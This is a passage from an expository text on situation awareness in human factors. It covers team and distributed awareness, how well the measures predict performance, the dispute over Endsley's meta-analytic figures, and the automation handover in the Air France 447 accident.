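| Weather | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 25% |
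| Traffic, software separates the flights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| Weather | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 40% |

With the software on, the controller expects fewer problems and has less use for each reading, so attention to the traffic falls from 75% to 60%. Under the model, this would explain how an operator slips out of the loop.

SEEV by itself predicts only where people look. A related model by Wickens and colleagues adds an estimate of awareness, which rises when a pilot attends to relevant information and decays when the pilot attends to other things. In that model, the controller who has forgotten B's altitude has lost some awareness but is likely to recover it promptly, because looking takes little effort and the information has high value. Wickens strongly endorses the concept of SA in the 2015 article and does not regard this model as an alternative to it.

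### Where the predictions differ

The disagreement over the forgotten altitude is partly about what to call it. Smith and Hancock might say the controller had SA where Endsley would record a gap in it, but both expected the controller to read the label and turn the aircraft in time. An experiment can't settle a disagreement over terms, and critics who consider the concept empty have emphasized such disputes.

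Situated theory holds that people rely on knowing where information is, so it predicts that rearranging the display just before the automation fails should badly slow their takeover. People who remember the values should still be able to act on them at first. If the display is unchanged, speed on SPAM probes should predict recovery better than SAGAT scores. Endsley's theory gives more weight to what the person already understands, so SAGAT questions about comprehension and projection should predict recovery even when all the values are still on the screen.

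A model based only on looking gives no reason to expect a difference in awareness between a supervisor and a controller who look at the same things for the same time. The perceptual cycle and Endsley's idea of passive processing, which emphasise what people do with the information, both allow the supervisor to understand less. Endsley and Kiris's navigation study favours these two accounts, because automation lowered comprehension but not knowledge of the facts. It is only a partial test, since it did not match where people looked across conditions.

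The theories agree on many other points. They all predict that experts will know better than novices what to check, and that an operator will be late in noticing a fault that automation hides from the display. They also predict that someone who stops looking at a changing situation will lose track of it, so a slow response after a long period of monitoring does not favour any one theory.

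## Situation awareness in teams and whole systems

A controller who forgets Flight B's altitude may be sitting next to a colleague who remembers it. Most control rooms and cockpits have more than one person on duty, so the outcome of an emergency often depends on whether a fact reaches the person who has to act on it. Endsley's account of team awareness starts from what each member knows. Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker start from the whole system, and count its instruments and documents as holders of awareness too.

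### What each member needs to know

Endsley's 1995 theory defines team SA as the degree to which "every team member possesses the SA required for ...". Shared SA is the degree to which members have the same accurate understanding of what more than one of them needs to know.

Suppose the controller has spotted the conflict between Flights A and B and told B to stop climbing at 34,000 feet. A planning controller, who agrees altitudes with neighbouring sectors, has overheard the instruction. B's pilot was distracted and missed it, and still intends to climb to 35,000 feet. The controller, the planning controller and the pilot each need four facts to do their jobs.

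| Fact | Controller | Planner | B's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| B must stop at 34,000 feet | Knows | Knows | **Does not know** |
| A is level at 35,000 feet | Knows | Knows | Not needed |
| The two routes cross | Knows | Knows | Not needed |
| B's rate of climb | Knows | Not needed | Knows |
| Altitude at which the next sector expects B | Not needed | Knows | Not needed |
| Weather ahead of B | Not needed | Not needed | Knows |
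| Highest altitude B can safely reach at its present weight | Not needed | Not needed | Knows |

The controller and planner know everything they need and the pilot knows three facts out of four, so average awareness is 92%. But B will climb through 34,000 feet, and unless somebody notices, the flights will lose separation four and a half minutes later. If the pilot had heard the instruction but didn't know about the weather, and the planner didn't know what the next sector expects, the average would drop to 83%, yet the flights would stay safely apart. The average is misleading because it treats one person's knowledge as making up for a gap in another's, which happens in a real team only if somebody passes the information on.

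Four of the facts are on more than one person's list, and the team has a common picture of three of them. But agreement isn't enough. If the controller had forgotten giving the new instruction, the controller and pilot would wrongly agree that B was going to 35,000 feet.

Endsley and William Jones later set out four things that help a team develop shared SA: requirements, devices, mechanisms and processes. In the example, the requirement is that both controller and pilot know B's limit, and the device is the radio. Mechanisms are mainly shared mental models, such as a pilot's knowledge that controllers often interrupt a climb because of traffic. The process that should have caught this mistake is the readback, in which the pilot repeats the instruction and the controller listens for errors.

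Salas and colleagues (1995), in *Situation Awareness and Team Performance*, put more weight on what people have in common, defining team SA as at least partly a shared understanding of the situation. Telling B's pilot about Flight A would improve the team's SA on that definition, but on Endsley's only if the pilot's duties required the information. Saner and colleagues (2009) found that shared SA also depended on position in an organisation, and was better among people further from the central team of a military command structure.

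### Awareness and losses in simulated air combat

In *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) tested whether teams with more team SA perform better. They had 39 F/A-18 pilots fly in groups of four, called flights, against computer-controlled enemies. The experimenters varied how much of the datalink, the system that sends tactical information to the cockpit displays, was working. When less of it worked, pilots had to tell each other more by radio.

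After each mission an instructor replayed it, stopped at the important decisions, and questioned the pilots about relevant facts, such as an enemy's position. For each fact, the instructor judged whether each pilot had perceived it, understood it and projected what would follow, and gave one point for each accurate answer. The four pilots' points added up to a score from 0 to 4 for each fact at each of these three levels, and the team's score was the average of these scores. A typical debrief covered 73 facts.

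| Datalink | Average team SA score | Own aircraft lost | Enemy aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working between aircraft and with the ground controller | 3.54 | 0.40 | 6.40 |
| Working between aircraft only | 2.58 | 0.70 | 5.53 |
| Off | 1.72 | 0.97 | 5.57 |

Flights with higher scores lost fewer aircraft under each condition, but with diminishing returns. When the datalink worked only between aircraft, the best-fitting curve was

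losses = 9.549 − 5.678*x* + 0.849*x*²

where *x* is the team's score. This gives 1.59 losses at a score of 2, 0.66 at 2.5, 0.16 at 3 and 0.08 at 3.5. Improving a poorly informed flight by half a point therefore saves almost one aircraft, while the same improvement in a well-informed flight saves less than a tenth of one. The curve accounted for 67% of the variation in losses between flights, and the corresponding curve for the full datalink accounted for 86%.

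Earlier studies usually found correlations of only 0.2 to 0.5 between SA and performance. Mansikka and colleagues think this is because those studies looked for a straight-line relationship when the true one is a curve. In their own data, the curve matters less than this explanation implies, since the straight-line correlations between Level 1 accuracy and losses were already about −0.8 in both of these conditions. Their stronger result is more likely due to how they measured SA. Instructors scored the pilots after the mission using a full replay, and may have found it hard to give a high SA score to a pilot who had just been shot down.

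The curve may also flatten partly because losses can't fall below zero. With the full datalink, the fitted curve rises from 0.1 losses at a score of 3.5 to 0.7 at a perfect 4, which is surely a result of fitting a quadratic to 15 flights. Those flights had 60 places for 39 pilots, so some pilots probably flew in more than one, which would make the results less independent than they look.

Awareness had much less to do with how many enemies a flight shot down. Mansikka and colleagues explain that pilots could find their early targets with their own sensors. Pilots then had to turn away from incoming missiles, and without the datalink they had to rebuild their picture from nothing when they turned back. That made them easier to hit, but they had already made many of their attacks by then.

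The study's measure is closer to shared SA than to team SA in Endsley's sense, because a flight gets a point for each pilot who knows a fact. A score of 3 could mean that the one pilot who didn't know the fact didn't need it, or that this pilot was about to be shot at. Scoring pilots only on what their own tasks required would distinguish these cases.

### Awareness spread across people and tools

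Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, begin with the example of a fire crew. A handheld analyser detects toxic gas, compares the level with a threshold and displays a warning. The fire-fighter carrying it reads the display and decides to get out. The incident commander sees the fire-fighter pause in a doorway, concludes that the crew is in danger and pulls everyone back. The commander has not been told the gas reading and does not need it to make the right decision.

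They call this distributed SA and define it as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". Knowledge is activated when the task currently requires it. The analyser counts as having some SA, at least in the sense that it holds relevant information. Awareness passes between people and devices through what these researchers call transactions, such as a spoken message, a glance at a display or, as here, a pause in a doorway.

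On this view, the crew members' pictures of the situation should be compatible but needn't be the same. Stanton and colleagues warn that making people explain their pictures to one another can delay action and draw attention to things they don't need. The air combat experiment offers some support, since the pilots who had to share everything by radio soon saturated their two channels. But those pilots had also lost the display that tracked the enemy for them, so talking may not have been the main problem.

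Stanton and colleagues say that people do need to know who or what is likely to have the information they lack, and call this knowledge meta-SA. It extends the situated theorists' idea of knowing where to look to include facts that a colleague knows.

Gorman, Cooke and Winner (2006), in *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments*, also look for awareness in the interactions between team members, but they measure it by how the team responds to problems. An experimenter might cut a communication link and watch whether the members notice and work around it. This tests the team directly but reveals little about its awareness when nothing unusual is happening.

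### From a transcript to a network

Researchers who study distributed SA draw it as a network of the things a system has to know about. Suppose a radio transcript has the controller telling Flight B to stop at 34,000 feet because of crossing traffic. The pilot answers only "Roger", and the planner then tells the next sector to expect B at 34,000. An analyst would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Pick out the words that carry content and discard the rest. This leaves "knowledge objects" such as Flight B, Flight A, altitude limit and conflict.
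2. Join the objects into simple statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object: "Flight B has altitude limit", "Flight B crosses Flight A", "altitude limit prevents conflict".
3. Merge statements that have an object in common, so that they form one network.
4. Mark which people and devices are using each object, and during which phase of the work.
5. For every object that someone needs, find the transaction that should have supplied it.

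The controller and planner are using the altitude limit, and the radar label shows it if the controller has entered it there. The failure is that nothing in the transcript shows the pilot is using it, because "Roger" acknowledges a message without repeating it. An analyst who stopped at the third step would miss this, since the merged network contains the altitude limit whether or not the pilot heard it.

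A network can also reveal other failures, such as when nobody has the information, it arrives too late, or someone passes on the wrong figure. A colleague may repair a failure before it does damage, as the planner would by noticing the missing readback.

Stanton and colleagues developed the method in a Royal Navy simulator of a frigate's operations room, using observation and interviews about critical decisions. Their network for air, surface and submarine threats had 64 knowledge objects. Twelve of these, including threat, range and intent, were linked to five or more others. Planning the mission involved seven of the twelve, identifying targets involved five, and engaging them involved ten. *Distributed situation awareness in an Airborne Warning and Control System* (2008) likewise found that awareness moved between people and equipment as an air battle went through its phases.

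The frigate network is better evidence of what the work demands than of what the crew knew. The analysts built it from expert interviews to represent the ideal knowledge for a mission, so it can't show what any crew member was unaware of on a given day. Stanton and colleagues suggest that the links between objects matter more than the individual objects, and that workload may rise as a crew has more objects to manage, but they left both ideas for later studies to test. Until someone shows that teams with better networks perform better, this work offers no result comparable to the figures for fighter pilots.

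### Who lost awareness at the level crossing?

In 2007 a truck drove into a passenger train at a level crossing near Kerang, in Victoria, Australia, and killed 11 people on the train. Investigators found no fault with the warning lights and could not determine why the driver had failed to respond to them in time. Prosecutors charged the driver, and a jury acquitted him.

Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2015), in *Broken components versus broken systems*, use this case to argue that systems, not individuals, lose SA. The driver had used the crossing once a week for seven years without meeting a train. He looked at the lights but did not perceive them as flashing. Reports of earlier near misses had not reached the people who could have acted on them, a risk assessment had given the crossing low priority for barriers, and features of the site hid the train. Salmon and colleagues conclude that the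 system failed to get the information to the driver. Although they were replying to Sidney Dekker, who objects to the concept of SA, they agree with him that blaming an accident on one person's lost awareness is unfair and unhelpful.

Their list of contributing factors is more convincing than the slogan. An investigator who looked only at the driver would never have asked about the near misses. But the final transaction was between a working light and a man looking at it, and it failed inside the driver's head. Explaining that failure requires psychology, perhaps the effect of some 350 uneventful crossings on what he expected to see. Salmon and colleagues also dismiss the barriers and extra warnings that the railway installed afterwards as an attempt to "fix" the driver, although by their own account the lack of barriers was one of the system's faults.

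In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley replies that awareness requires a mind. Calling a display or a report SA confuses the source of awareness with awareness itself. An artefact could have awareness only if it were "a cognizant and independent decision maker". Endsley adds that if awareness belonged to the system, a team would have enough of it as long as the fact existed somewhere, even if the person who needed it never found out. She argues that her own model already covers teams, with displays and radios as the devices that help people share what they know.

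The objection about facts existing "somewhere" is weak, because Stanton and colleagues treat a fact that never reaches the right person as a failure. Endsley's objection to the word "aware" is stronger. In *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, Stanton, Salmon and Walker write that instruments and autopilots have to be "aware" to function, but replacing "are aware of" with "have information about" would not change their analysis. The choice of terms would not change the remedy for the missed instruction to Flight B either. Endsley would say that the pilot lacked a fact his duties required, and Stanton and colleagues would say that a transaction failed, but both would recommend a proper readback.

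The choice of model affects where people look first. Interviewing and testing individuals can reveal that someone had every fact and still misunderstood the situation, as users of automation did in Endsley and Kiris's navigation study. The distributed approach deliberately leaves out such differences between individuals, but it is better at finding information that reached an office or a computer and was not passed on. The review by Stanton, Salmon and Walker sensibly recommends choosing a model according to the problem.

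### Information that only the automation has

In the icing example, the autopilot's computer records how much nose-up elevator it has added. If the pilots' controls don't move with the autopilot and no display shows the amount, neither pilot knows it.

In Endsley's terms, nobody is aware of the change, and the crew's team SA is deficient if their duties require them to know. In distributed terms, the system has the information, but the transaction with the pilots is missing. An article in HindSight (2021), an air traffic safety magazine, blames designers for gaps like this, arguing that they haven't fully considered what information automation needs or what it must give its operators.

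The distributed approach usefully distinguishes information that some part of the system already has from information that no part has. The autopilot has the elevator position, and a better display would give it to the pilots. Without an ice detector, the autopilot has no information about the ice, which only a new sensor or a pilot who worked it out could supply. Endsley's error categories put both cases under "data not available".

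It is harder to say whether the pilots need to know, because the answer changes when the automation fails. As long as the autopilot can control the aircraft, the crew can arguably leave the elevator to it, just as the fire commander left the gas reading to the analyser. Once it disconnects, the pilot flying takes over its job and needs the facts it was using. A team's SA can thus become inadequate in a second without anyone forgetting anything. A message at that moment could supply the missing figure, but the pilot would still have to work out what it meant while trying to control the aircraft.

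## Whether situation awareness is a valid scientific construct

Rival theories place situation awareness (SA) in different parts of a person or system, but all of them treat it as something real that can be present or missing. Some researchers doubt that its absence can explain anything. SA is what psychologists call a construct, which means that researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from what people say and do. A construct is valid if its tests measure what they are supposed to and if it helps to explain or predict something else. Critics object that explanations based on SA are circular, that no result could prove them wrong, that older concepts already describe the same things, and that the term harms the operators it was meant to help.

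### Circular explanations

Suppose Flights A and B lose separation, and an investigator concludes that the controller had lost SA. The investigator's evidence is that the controller failed to stop B's climb, so the explanation only renames the error. John Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*, warned that SA used this way is "presented as the cause of itself". Flach was willing to keep the term as a description of something that happens to operators, since a description invites research into the causes.

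Billings agreed in the proceedings edited by Garland and Endsley, calling SA an abstraction that nobody can measure and that researchers should not use to explain an error. But he thought investigators could measure how much an operator knows about the relevant parts of a situation, and that knowledge is what Endsley means by SA. Billings mainly objected to treating the abstraction as a cause.

Measuring awareness before the outcome avoids this circular reasoning. Suppose 12 of 24 controllers show in their answers to SAGAT questions that they know flights A and B will conflict. Of those 12, 10 go on to separate the flights in time, compared with 6 of the other 12. The two groups could have done equally well, so we learn more from the result than that some controllers failed.

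This works only if the measure is separate from the outcome. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) point out in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that researchers occasionally use task performance itself as their measure of SA, which makes the reasoning circular again. Accident investigators have a similar problem, because they can't question a crew just before the error. A voice recording may help if a pilot reads out a wrong altitude a minute earlier. Without such evidence, Flach's objection still applies to accident reports, though experiments can avoid it.

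### Folk models

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that human factors researchers rely too much on commonsense explanations, which they called folk models. They objected that folk models substitute one label for another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no result could falsify them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Their main example was complacency, but they also regarded loss of SA as a folk model, according to Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015) in *Situation awareness: Valid or fallacious?*. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to focus more on how people perform and less on uncertain states of mind.

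Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, replied that situation awareness is distinct from performance and that researchers can measure it through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings. They also argued that a person's awareness can be compared with the true state of the world. A controller who believes an aircraft is at 33,000 feet when it is at 34,000 is wrong, whether or not anything bad happens.

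The complaint about relabelling applies to the investigator in the example but not to a good experiment. Endsley and Kiris found that people who used automation knew the facts roughly as well as people who did not, but understood them less well. If situation awareness were only another name for failure, measuring it could not have distinguished knowing the facts from understanding them.

Some claims about situation awareness (SA) are easier to falsify than others. A prediction that automating a particular decision will lower SA can fail, and some have. In Endsley and Kaber's task with moving boxes, SA was higher when the computer made the choice. The general claim that SA makes good performance more likely is much harder to refute, because it allows for well-informed controllers who fail and badly informed ones who get lucky. Claims about probability are testable if they come with numbers.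 Not every smoker gets lung cancer, but equal rates among smokers and non-smokers would be strong evidence against the theory that smoking causes it. Supporters of SA would similarly need to state beforehand which kinds of awareness should predict which kinds of performance, and roughly how strongly.

Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, overstate the case when they consider the folk-model critique "thoroughly debunked". Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens showed that SA is measurable and that experiments can contradict specific predictions about it, but measuring SA doesn't establish what an operator ought to have known. Carsten and Vanderhaegen quote Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who thought it futile to look for the most important contents of SA because the significance of any fact depends on its context. Somebody has to choose what to ask operators, and the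 questions may leave out an aircraft that turns out to matter.

### Whether attention, memory and knowledge are enough

An air traffic controller can miss a conflict between two aircraft by never looking at one aircraft's label, by looking and then forgetting it, or by never having learned that the routes cross. Psychologists can explain these failures by attention, memory and a gap in knowledge, respectively, without using the word "awareness". Sarter and Woods, quoted in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, called situation awareness a label for "a variety of cognitive processing activities".

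Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argue that SA differs from attention and memory because it is a diagnosis of the current situation, which those processes help produce. Two controllers with equally good memories will know different things if one was on the telephone when an aircraft received its clearance. In the 2021 review, Endsley also found that SAGAT did not rely too heavily on memory.

None of this answers the objection, because a person's awareness might still be entirely predictable from where they looked and what they already knew. To test this, researchers could predict takeover times from eye movements, a memory test and a knowledge test, then add SAGAT scores to the prediction. If the first three explain 20% of the variation in takeover times and adding SAGAT raises this to 30%, awareness provides information that is not in the other measures. If the figure stays at 20%, SA is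 redundant as a predictor. It could still be a useful summary for designers, just as a bank balance is useful even though it can be calculated from the payments in and out.

Some evidence favours the critics. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes studies in which eye tracking did not correlate with direct tests of SA and was much more strongly associated with performance than those tests were. But these are the cases where the two kinds of measure disagreed, so they are a poor guide to how often awareness adds nothing.

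### "Losing situation awareness" as an accusation

In 2015, Sidney Dekker objected to how the term is used outside the laboratory. He described a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had lost situation awareness and was therefore negligent in an accident that killed two people. He also cited the inquest into the deaths of three British soldiers in Afghanistan in 2007. The coroner found that the crew of an American jet had lost situational awareness and were looking at the wrong village when they dropped their bomb.

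Dekker argues that "loss of situation awareness" is only the difference between what the operator knew then and what the investigator knows now. With hindsight, an investigator can always find some fact that the operator lacked. A lawyer can then present that gap as a breach of duty and cite papers on the importance of SA as evidence. Dekker and a colleague wrote that one operator was in prison because prosecutors had successfully argued that he neglected a duty to maintain SA, but the two conceded that he might have gone to prison on some other charge.

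According to Carsten and Vanderhaegen, Endsley answered that using the concept does not imply blaming the operator, and that it helps designers find what to improve. The reply is right about the theory, since half the error categories Endsley derived from it could point to a bad display or poor training. But the reply doesn't address the misuse, which can continue however good the theory is.

The harm is also not evidence that SA is invalid, since a court can misuse an accurate blood test. An independent measure might even help the defence. If 12 of 24 qualified controllers miss the same conflict on the same display, it is hard to call one of them negligent. Investigators could avoid much of the trouble by stating what the controller did not know and why. A designer can see what to fix from "The controller did not know that B had clearance to climb, because two labels overlapped", and that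 statement is harder to turn into an accusation than "the controller lost situation awareness". Salmon and colleagues prefer to attribute the loss to the whole system, which shifts the blame but keeps the vague phrase.

### How well awareness predicts performance

If SA is worth measuring, people who score higher on it should usually perform better. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022), in *The validity of situation awareness for performance*, combined 678 correlations between SA and performance from 77 papers, which together used ten measures of SA. The average correlation was *r* = 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one.

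A correlation of 0.26 means that about 7% of the variation in performance goes with variation in awareness (0.26² = 0.068). The other 93% goes with everything else, including skill, luck and measurement error. Suppose takeover times have a standard deviation of 4 seconds. Someone whose awareness is one standard deviation above average should take over about 1 second faster than average (0.26 × 4). Predictions of takeover time would typically be off by 3.9 seconds with awareness scores and 4 seconds without them.

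Individual correlations also vary widely around the average, with a plausible range that Bakdash and colleagues put at −0.15 to 0.60. At the top of that range, awareness accounts for 36% of the variation in performance, while at the bottom, people with better awareness do slightly worse. The average itself is clearly above zero, but the relationship differs from one task or measure to another, for reasons that the analysis could not explain. A designer who knows only that a new display raises SA scores therefore can't assume that it will improve takeovers.

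Imprecise tests may be hiding a stronger relationship. Random errors of measurement pull a correlation towards zero, according to the formula

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the SA test × reliability of the performance measure)

where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If both reliabilities were 0.6, the true correlation behind an observed 0.26 would be 0.26 ÷ 0.6 = 0.43, or 19% of the variation. Values that low are possible. In one study of nursing students covered by *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a common index of reliability for SAGAT ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. That index assumes that all the questions measure the same thing, though, and knowing B's altitude need not go with knowing the weather.

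### The dispute over Endsley's figures

Endsley's own 2021 review of 243 studies gives a much higher mean correlation between objective measures of SA and performance, 0.46. The measures were predictive in 89% of the studies that made this comparison. Endsley and Sasangohar cited the review in reply to De Winter and Eisma (2024), who had complained in *Ergonomics & Human factors* that the field's terms hardly predict anything.

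Bakdash and colleagues had already objected to how Endsley arrived at these numbers. Endsley counted a paper as fully predictive if at least one of its correlations between SA and performance was positive and statistically significant, however many others were not, and calculated each paper's mean from only the correlations that were significant or nearly so.

This rule sets a minimum for the average. The typical study had 24 participants, so a correlation had to reach about 0.34 to be significant on Endsley's one-sided test, or 0.27 to count as nearly significant. Even if awareness were unrelated to performance, every correlation included from such a study would be at least 0.27.

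Bakdash and colleagues recalculated the average for 38 of Endsley's 46 papers using all 241 reported correlations, including 124 that the filter would have discarded.

| Analysis | Correlations included | Mean *r* | Share of variation | Chance that the more aware of two people performs better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakdash and colleagues (2022) | All those reported in 77 papers | 0.26 | 7% | 58% |
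| Bakdash and colleagues (2020) | All those reported in 38 of Endsley's papers | 0.29 | 8% | 59% |
| Endsley | Significant or nearly significant ones | 0.46 | 21% | 65% |

The last column assumes that both scores follow a normal curve. A coin toss would give 50%.

The 89% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because even a modest relationship would make most papers "predictive" on this rule. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41% chance of finding a given correlation significant. The chance of at least one significant result in *k* independent attempts is 1 − 0.59<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 79% for three correlations and 88% for four. The figure is still some evidence of a relationship, because without one, only about 19% of papers with four correlations would pass.

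Endsley and Sasangohar object that Bakdash and colleagues ignored the logical links between particular kinds of awareness and particular kinds of performance. The objection is reasonable, because nobody expects knowledge of the weather to predict how fast a controller separates two flights, and including such irrelevant pairs lowers the average correlation. If a study found correlations of 0.40 and 0.30 for two relevant pairs and 0.05 for each of two irrelevant ones, the overall average would be 0.20, but the average for the relevant pairs would be 0.35. A researcher could defend the higher number by listing the relevant pairs before seeing the results. Endsley's filter instead used statistical significance to decide which pairs were relevant, so it would drop a relevant pair with a weak correlation and keep an irrelevant one that was significant by chance.

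The lower averages may still be too high. In 14 of the papers, Bakdash and colleagues counted 139 "ghost results", correlations that the researchers had evidently tested but left out or described only as not significant. Most were presumably small. To stay close to Endsley's set, Bakdash and colleagues also kept ten papers in the recalculation that had treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people.

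A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combined 87 studies published from 2000 to 2024 and found a moderate positive association between SA and task performance. Researchers usually call a correlation of around 0.3 moderate, so this result is closer to those of Bakdash and colleagues than to 0.46. Of the factors that might influence SA, task type had the strongest association with it, which is another reason not to rely on one average for every job.

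### Do the tests measure awareness?

A weak correlation could mean that awareness matters little or that the tests measure it badly. Endsley judged the tests partly by their sensitivity, the share of studies in which a test detected an expected difference in awareness, such as one between experts and novices. SAGAT scored 94%, real-time probes 73% and SPAM 64%.

The 94% comes from 64 studies that used SAGAT as Endsley prescribes, with enough participants, freezes during the task and separate scores for each level or question. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports 85.5% across all 152 studies, which still leaves SAGAT well ahead. But Bakdash and colleagues note that a study also needed only one significant difference to count as a success. With ten independent questions and no real difference in awareness, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>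 ≈ 40%. Analysing many SAGAT questions separately therefore gives a study more chances to succeed than using a test with a single score.

A test can also be sensitive to something other than situation awareness. SPAM's scores are confounded with workload, and SPAM interfered with people's work in 6 of the 15 studies that checked. None of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT found that it affected performance or workload. Sarter and Woods worried that a question may remind people of something they were not thinking about. A controller asked which flights will conflict may work it out on the spot, and then respond better once the simulation resumes. Comparing performance with and without freezes would detect a large effect, but not a rise in awareness too small to change performance.

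Different tests of the same construct should also agree. Most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation, probably because SART also reflects confidence and workload. A finding about "SA" from one test may therefore not hold on another. But weak tests can't fully explain the low average correlation with performance in the 2022 meta-analysis, because Bakdash and colleagues found average correlations of about medium size or smaller for every measure they examined.

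*Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends SAGAT, but the favourable evidence it cites on the test's sensitivity and ability to predict performance comes largely from Endsley's reviews. Many different researchers ran the underlying experiments, which makes this less of a weakness, but an independent review of sensitivity that counted every result would still be useful.

### What would show that lost awareness causes poor takeovers

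Even a strong correlation between situation awareness and performance would not show that one causes the other, since skilled operators may do better on both. Performance can also affect awareness. A controller who separates flights early has less to keep track of than one who acts late and soon has several conflicts to remember.

Combining people who used different levels of automation can also produce a misleading correlation between awareness and recovery time. Suppose everyone who had been controlling the system answers 80% of the SAGAT questions correctly and takes 10 seconds to recover, while everyone who had been supervising it answers 60% correctly and takes 15 seconds. Awareness and recovery time are perfectly correlated across the sample, but supervising might have lowered awareness and separately slowed recovery by depriving people of practice.

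A mediation analysis tries to separate these routes. Researchers estimate how much automation lowers awareness, then how much a loss of awareness slows recovery among people who had the same automation. Suppose automation still lowers the average score by 20 points, but scores now vary within each group. If each point lost goes with an extra 0.1 seconds of delay among people in the same group, the route through awareness accounts for 20 × 0.1 = 2 seconds of the 5-second delay, and the other 3 seconds come from something else.

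Assigning people to automation at random protects only the first of those estimates from confounding. The supervisors' awareness wasn't randomly assigned, so those who scored well may have been more skilled, and their skill may account for part of the 2 seconds. Awareness is also hard to measure, because asking people questions just before the failure could alert them to it, and researchers can't match awareness to recovery if they measure the two in separate trials, as Endsley and Kaber did.

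The better test is to change awareness directly. At the moment of failure, the researchers would give a randomly chosen half of the participants a short message with relevant facts, such as B's altitude, its clearance and the crossing routes, but no instructions. The other half would get an equally long message about something irrelevant, so that both groups were equally alerted and interrupted. The researchers would use SAGAT questions in separate trials to check that the factual message raised awareness. The recovery times below are invented.

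| Role before the failure | Irrelevant message | Facts about the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Supervising | 15 seconds | 12 seconds |

Here the facts cut the gap between supervisors and controllers from 5 seconds to 2, which would be good evidence that missing awareness caused those 3 seconds of delay. The comparison with controllers is essential because if the message had also cut their time by 3 seconds, to 7, the gap would have stayed at 5 seconds and the result would have shown only that information helps both groups. If the facts raised the supervisors' SAGAT scores without making them faster, the delay would more likely come from lack of practice or the need to switch tasks, and a more informative display would do little to shorten it.

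## Automation and lost awareness in aviation accidents

Accident investigators work from recordings of the instruments, the controls and the pilots' voices, which often show the step at which an intervention went wrong. It is much harder to tell whether the crew had lost awareness and whether automation was the reason, because investigators can't freeze a flight to question the pilots or randomly assign crews to different roles.

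### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructs the flight's last minutes. The captain had left the cockpit to rest. The copilot in the right-hand seat was flying, and a more experienced copilot in the left-hand seat was monitoring.

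Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that sense airspeed. When the computers received conflicting speeds, the autopilot and autothrust (automatic control of engine power) disconnected. The flight controls also changed from "normal law", which stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which in this case did not prevent a stall. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which it meets the air (the angle of attack) is too steep. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

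| Time after disconnection | Instruments and warnings | What the crew said and did | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 seconds | The left-hand speed display drops from about 275 to 60 knots. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. | The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up while correcting a roll. | Carrying out the response: the inputs are too large |
| 11–20 seconds | The screen lists several failures, but none of the messages names airspeed as the problem. | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" and reads out messages. | Choosing a response: neither pilot calls for the unreliable-airspeed procedure |
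| 20–45 seconds | The left-hand speed becomes correct again. The aircraft climbs through 37,000 feet. | The monitoring pilot asks the other several times to descend. He lowers the nose, but too little. | Carrying out the response |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The aircraft begins to shake. | The pilot flying applies full power and keeps pulling up. Nobody mentions a stall. | Identifying the stall |
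| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. The climb peaks at about 38,000 feet. | He is still pulling up. | Identifying the stall |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The aircraft is falling at 10,000 feet a minute. The speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. | The captain returns. The copilots tell him they have lost control. | Identifying the stall: the captain does not recognise it either |
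| From about 2 minutes 10 seconds | When the pilot flying lowers the nose, the speeds return and so does the stall warning. | At least twice, he pulls up as the warning sounds. | Identifying the stall |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends with the nose 16 degrees up. | | |

The pilots noticed the disconnection immediately, so the accident did not begin with slow detection. Within 11 seconds they also noticed that the speeds were wrong, but they never connected this with the right procedure.

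### What the recordings establish about the pilots

The BEA established that the pilot's inputs caused the climb. In a simulation without them, the aircraft gradually rolled, but its pitch and altitude changed very little. The BEA inferred possible reasons why he pulled up. The blocked probes had made the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet, and he may have tried to regain it. He may also have been preoccupied with the roll, or acting on an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud.

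The pilots' silence about the stall is just as ambiguous. They may not have registered the warning, or they may have dismissed it as false. The BEA also suggests that the pilot flying feared the aircraft was going too fast. He reduced power shortly before the long stall warning. About 50 seconds after it started, he said he had the impression of speed, then cut the power to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Between these two power reductions, however, he selected full power, which is consistent with responding to a stall. The BEA concluded that he was mixing responses to two opposite problems, which is plausible but impossible to confirm.

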